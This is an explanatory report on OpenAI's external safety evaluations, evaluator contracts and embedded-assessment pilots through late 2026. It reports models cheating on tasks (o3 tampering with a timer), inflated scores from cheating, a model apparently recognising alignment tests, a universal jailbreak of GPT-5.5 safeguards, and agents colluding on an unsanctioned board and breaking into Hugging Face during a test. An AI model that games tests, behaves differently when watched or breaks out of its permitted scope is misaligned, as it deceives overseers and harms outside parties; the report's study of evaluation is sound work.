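| GPT-5, August 2025 | Four weeks before release | GPT-5, with access to its reasoning |

The GPT-4.5 figure comes from METR. For o3, OpenAI wrote in the system card that METR's work spanned 15 days, while The Decoder described a three-week evaluation. The shorter figure fits somewhat better with OpenAI's answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks. Asked for the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had to o3, OpenAI chose "more than two weeks", although "more than three" was also an option. So METR had longer than a few days, though the newspaper's sources may have included people who had less time.

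METR considered the time it had to test o3 short. TechCrunch quoted METR as saying that more effort would probably have improved o3's performance. This work, called elicitation, takes time because evaluators must learn which tools and instructions suit a new model. METR estimated that o3 could complete, with 50% reliability, tasks that take people about an hour and a half. It also caught o3 cheating in roughly 1% of attempts, for instance by tampering with the timer on a task that rewarded fast code. METR did not think that o3 posed a significant catastrophic risk, but said that testing capabilities before release was not enough on its own to manage risk.

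The GPT-5 evaluation was considerably better. METR had access to the model four weeks before release, and according to Lucas Sato of METR, it sent OpenAI an interim report on 1 August, six days before the launch. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes using an AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning. The review found many cases of cheating but helped persuade METR that the model was unlikely to be sandbagging. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. METR had to rely on OpenAI to answer honestly, but the answers gave it information that it could not have got from the model. METR did not assess misuse or the model's alignment.

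For later models, the version testers had is easier to establish than how long they had it. Apollo Research tested near-final checkpoints of GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, whose system cards came out on 5 February and 5 March 2026. METR had four weeks with GPT-5, so an evaluator who wanted as long with GPT-5.4 would have had to start the day GPT-5.3-Codex came out. Even if OpenAI gives every evaluator a month, a small organisation may find it hard to keep up with releases this close together.

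### What a good evaluation should disclose

*A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, which OpenAI published on 29 May 2026, argues that a score means little without details of the "harness", the software that gives a model its tools, keeps track of its work and lets it recover from mistakes. A model that fails a long task in a simple harness may finish it in a better one.

Test results also depend on how much text a model is allowed to process. When UK AISI raised the limit in a simulated cyberattack from 10 million to 100 million tokens (small pieces of text), performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the higher limit. OpenAI concludes that evaluators should call a score a lower bound when performance is still improving at the limit.

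The results of safeguard tests also depend on the setup. UK AISI's expert red teamers attacked the cybersecurity safeguards of GPT-5.5, a model from April 2026, and found a universal jailbreak that worked across the malicious requests OpenAI had given them. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that made the attack more effective. OpenAI argues that such a test should match the attacker it is meant to represent. Simple prompts would have shown only how well the safeguards resist simple prompts, while too large a budget can make a weakness look more serious than it is. OpenAI does not say in the playbook whether the institute tested GPT-5.5 before or after its release, or whether the company has fixed the weakness.

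The playbook asks evaluators to disclose:

- what claim the evaluation is meant to support
- what the tasks tested
- the model, harness, tools and safeguards
- the budget, including attempts, running time and cost
- how they tried to draw out the model's best performance
- how they checked for cheating, refusals, sandbagging, faulty tasks and leaked answers

These checks can change a result substantially. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. When METR stopped counting successes achieved by cheating, the estimate fell to about six hours. Apollo's test of GPT-5.5 for sandbagging was harder to interpret. The model answered correctly even when it had reason to think that a high score might stop its release. But in 52% of those samples, its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected an alignment test, so it might behave differently when it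 does not suspect one.

The list is good, and the o1 report from 2024 already meets much of it. But OpenAI does not ask evaluators to disclose three things critics had repeatedly asked about: how many days they had before release, who paid them, and whether the company could edit their findings. (METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it accepts free access and tokens from companies.) Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* repeated the playbook's main demands and called for a stronger CAISI.

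In work dated 9 July 2026, Apollo compared GPT-5.6 Sol with recent OpenAI models and pre-release checkpoints, and found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming. It had reached a similar conclusion about GPT-5.5 in April. Such comparisons are useful for spotting sudden changes, but they could miss a risk that grows slowly from one model to the next. They also do not show that a model will behave well. Also in July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and METR later investigated the incident.

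### Federal access in 2026

By mid-2026, the US government had a larger role in releases. An executive order that June called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but OpenAI initially limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. That month, the Commerce Department also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

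The July 2023 pledge gave nobody outside OpenAI the power to hold back a model. The GPT-5.6 launch suggests that the government had acquired something close to that power, although formally OpenAI was agreeing to a request. The government gets at most thirty days, about as long as METR had with GPT-5, and could get much less. Outsiders cannot easily check how the arrangement works. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials were still withholding the details in early November.

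## Assessors inside the company and the right to publish, November 2025 to December 2026

The July 2023 pledge gave outside evaluators no right to publish their findings, so even those who had weeks with a model could publish only what their contracts with OpenAI allowed. In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with organisations that test its models before release.

### What the contracts allowed

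Under the terms in one excerpt, evaluators could use their work for non-commercial research and publication, but they had to show OpenAI anything they wanted to publish and get its written approval first. They also needed written permission to disclose confidential information, which included OpenAI's unreleased models, their outputs, and anything the evaluators had produced using them.

A model counted as unreleased if the public did not yet have it on the date the evaluator proposed to publish. The definition also covered "versions and snapshots" of models, and evaluators often test checkpoints that the public never gets. On a plain reading, results from such a checkpoint stayed confidential even after OpenAI released the finished model, so waiting for the launch would not always have let evaluators publish.

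Suppose an evaluator discovered three weeks before a launch that a checkpoint cheated on programming tasks. It could tell OpenAI but not the public. After the launch, it could run the same tasks on the released model. If that model also cheated, the first excerpt still required OpenAI's approval to publish the result, while another exempted non-commercial research on the public version. If the released model did not cheat, the evaluator would have needed permission to reveal that an earlier version had. The contract with the exemption also ended most confidentiality duties after two years, though not those covering trade secrets.

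OpenAI said it reviewed drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the approval clause did not limit it to those grounds or set a deadline for its answer. Another clause made the contract's terms confidential, so evaluators could not freely tell readers what restrictions they had accepted. Members of the Red Teaming Network had agreed to similar secrecy, but such secrecy matters more for organisations that are supposed to reach their own conclusions.

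OpenAI approved substantial reports, including those by METR and the security company Irregular on GPT-5 and by Apollo Research on o1. Readers cannot tell whether OpenAI refused or changed others.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models, and some decline. Payment never depends on the results. This removes the most direct conflict of interest, but an evaluator that wants access to the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI even if it declines payment.

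### The July break-in and the case for deeper access

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a cybersecurity test. A model could cause harm outside the company even when the public was not using it.

METR investigated from outside and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that August. It found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. METR also stress-tested OpenAI's internal monitoring that summer.

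Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the break-in to argue that outsiders need to work inside AI companies. Until recently, evaluators often got only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. By then a company may have been using the model internally for a long time, and a misaligned model could already have run unauthorized copies of itself or tampered with its successor's training. Many risks also depend on company practices that an evaluator cannot learn about from the model's answers, such as whether monitoring covers every use of a model and how staff respond to a warning.

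Apollo's third point is that models may recognise a test, a problem Apollo had already run into with GPT-5.5. Records of ordinary use would help because they show what a model did when it was not being tested.

Apollo concludes that outsiders need access equivalent to an employee's. It has an interest in that conclusion, because it was preparing to offer such assessments itself. But its argument from the break-in is hard to dispute, since a test shortly before release comes too late to catch something that happens during development.

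An outside tester's access can range from a customer's to an employee's. At the lowest level, the tester sends prompts to the finished model. At the next, the tester may also get unreleased checkpoints, the chain of thought, or versions without safeguards. OpenAI gave the evaluators of GPT-5 roughly this level of access. A third level adds records of training and internal use, and some staff to explain them. An outsider with employee-like access could also look around without asking for each item, and might find problems that nobody at the company had thought to ask about.

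### What OpenAI promised in September

Anthropic promised this last kind of access before OpenAI did, through a programme of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

Ten days later, OpenAI announced that outsiders would assess its models during training as well as before launch. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that the company named no partner and set no terms of access. The same day, OpenAI published a longer document on what the assessors should do, written by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with external safety experts.

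*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) explains two terms that the document relies on. A safety claim is a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test, such as that its training did not reward deception. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of some activity, and it must state its assumptions and the risk that remains.

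OpenAI wanted outsiders to assess safety cases for training, evaluation, internal use and public release. These assessors would judge whether the evidence was sound and whether staff had kept to the conditions in the safety case. OpenAI also wanted them to test its safeguards with "grey box" access, meaning that a tester has partial knowledge of how a system works inside. It expected to divide the work among several assessors according to their expertise.

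This was a considerable improvement on the methodology reviews of 2025, in which outsiders checked particular experiments. But the company would still write the claims that the assessors checked. It would also get time to fix problems before assessors published them, and could request redactions. That delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a finding that training had rewarded deception, which gives criminals little to use.

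Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also recommends organising assessments around safety claims, which evaluators would try to verify or falsify. It warns that such assessments "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. OpenAI's plans addressed evaluators' access more than the influence of their findings.

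The White House accord of 29 September covers internal controls and board committees as well as an external auditor. Like the 2023 pledge, it has no penalty for companies that break it.

### The October firings

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

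The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and cited an investigation that found the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety.

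Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. The two accounts partly overlap, since Korbak could have had permission to talk to METR and still have broken a rule about what to share or how. The public evidence does not show whether that happened.

The firings could affect outside assessments whichever account is right. An assessor depends on staff to say which records matter and which tests they distrust, and staff may say less if they believe a colleague lost their job over a conversation with METR. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement on safety. They also worried that the company was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. Koch (2026), who works with AI whistleblowers, cited the firings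 in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* as evidence of the danger in letting companies do so.

### The four pilots

On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit research lab that studies how AI models behave. Goodfire is a company that works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer.

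| Assessor | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems, some researchers |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints from that run, records of what the model did in training and tests, monitoring records |
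| Transluce | Judge how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts, safety case documents |
| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training by analysing the insides of models | The internal workings of models, studied on Goodfire's own platform |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, with rewards for success. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task properly, for instance by tampering with a test.

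All four have more access than the evaluators of GPT-5 did, since they can study how OpenAI trains or tests its models as well as the models themselves. METR seems to have the most freedom within its assignment. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR will set its own priorities and choose which experiments to run. But its first assessment covers only one training run. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in outline on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

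Goodfire's pilot is the least like a third-party assessment. It is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to improve their models, so it is not a public check on the company, although Goodfire also plans to publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the pilot looks much like contract work. The post also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which suggests that Goodfire values its independence.

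Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger pilot, in which a team of six works inside OpenAI for four months. The team will examine whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' control, whether tests can provoke this behaviour, whether it occurs when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether it would be visible in the models' reasoning. Apollo plans to publish two reports.

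OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion, but cannot ask for a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how redactions affected its conclusions. It calls its rights to describe the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and considers them essential. These rights are a clear improvement on the 2025 excerpts, for which the contract's terms were confidential.

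The rules on conversations with staff are tighter. Apollo may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If any other employee approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI confirms it in a formal attestation. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been off for a week, Apollo could report this only if it found the gap in the logs or OpenAI confirmed it. Otherwise, Apollo could disclose only that OpenAI had declined to confirm the point and how this limited the assessment.

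Requiring confirmation is reasonable, since a remark in a corridor may be wrong. But the approval of contacts is harder to defend, because an employee with a serious concern may not want OpenAI to know about the conversation, especially after the events of October.

### Transluce's terms

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published three days before OpenAI's own announcement, sets out the pilot's terms. The pilot lasts six weeks, starting in early December 2026. Transluce takes no payment for itself or its staff, though OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can screen them for security problems, confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest.

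The Transluce team can read the models' raw chains of thought and a large number of transcripts from past training and testing. It can also run some of its own tests on the models. This should let it compare OpenAI's test results for a model with how the model behaved. If the team found deception in transcripts that OpenAI's tests had marked as normal, it would have direct evidence of a gap in those tests.

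Transluce may ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how any refusals affected its conclusions. Publishing a refusal could embarrass OpenAI, but Transluce would still lack the evidence.

Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees it before publication and can ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can disclose if the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions, but readers may still not see all the evidence for a claim.

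The other, more serious restriction is that Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models, which include at least one of the models it will study. It could report, subject to redaction, that a released model deceived its users, but not that an internal model did. Yet the Hugging Face break-in arose during development, and Apollo's case for embedded evaluators rests largely on the dangers of unreleased models.

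Transluce will still give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety for the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so OpenAI's managers won't be the only people who see them. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it goes first to its contact at the company, then to executives and the committee. If that isn't enough, it can approach the committee directly as the last stage of appeal. This protects Transluce against attempts by the team it assesses to suppress its findings. But the committee is part of OpenAI's governance, and no outside body can overrule it.

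Transluce writes that the arrangement is "not comparable to" employee-level or employee-like access. It calls the pilot a first step and intends to do a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, although the two sides have not settled the details.

### The dispute over access

Critics said the pilots were much narrower than what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argued that interviews matter because employees can tell assessors what they are missing.

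Korbak wrote that embedded auditing would achieve its aims only if auditors really had employee-level access, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". Korbak called Altman's phrase an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly.

Mowshowitz was more positive. He welcomed the pilots, since nobody had forced OpenAI to run them, and considered the partners credible and the investigations worthwhile. He also accepted that the pilots might satisfy the September accord, which OpenAI cited when it announced them. But OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger promise, and Mowshowitz took this as a sign that the company was backing away from it.

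Ahmad replied that OpenAI was giving assessors "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" its researchers use, choosing those that mattered most for the safety claims at issue. Gaby Raila, a spokesperson, said that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI also said assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

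These replies give reasons for a limited pilot but do not show that it matches the promise. The disagreement is partly about what the assessors' job is. If it is to check particular claims, OpenAI can reasonably give them only the relevant records, especially since wider access makes leaks more likely. If they must also find dangers that OpenAI has overlooked, they need to see material whose relevance is not obvious in advance.

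By early December, Apollo complained that it could not do even the narrower job. Alex Meinke, its head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, who leads OpenAI's research, called this a mischaracterisation of the "initial access" the company had intended to give. Chen was disappointed by what OpenAI saw as an attempt to influence its decision during the talks.

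Chen's wording allows for wider access later, and OpenAI had planned Apollo's assessment in two stages. But Meinke's complaint, if accurate, is serious. Seeing part of one model's training might help Apollo judge whether that training encouraged subversion, but it could not show whether models had attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them, one of the four questions OpenAI and Apollo had announced. In a memo, Nightingale likewise judged the access insufficient to assess the claims in Apollo's assignment.

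According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had already said that the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told Axios that the company had "walked the walk" on safety. Apollo and OpenAI were still in talks on 5 December.
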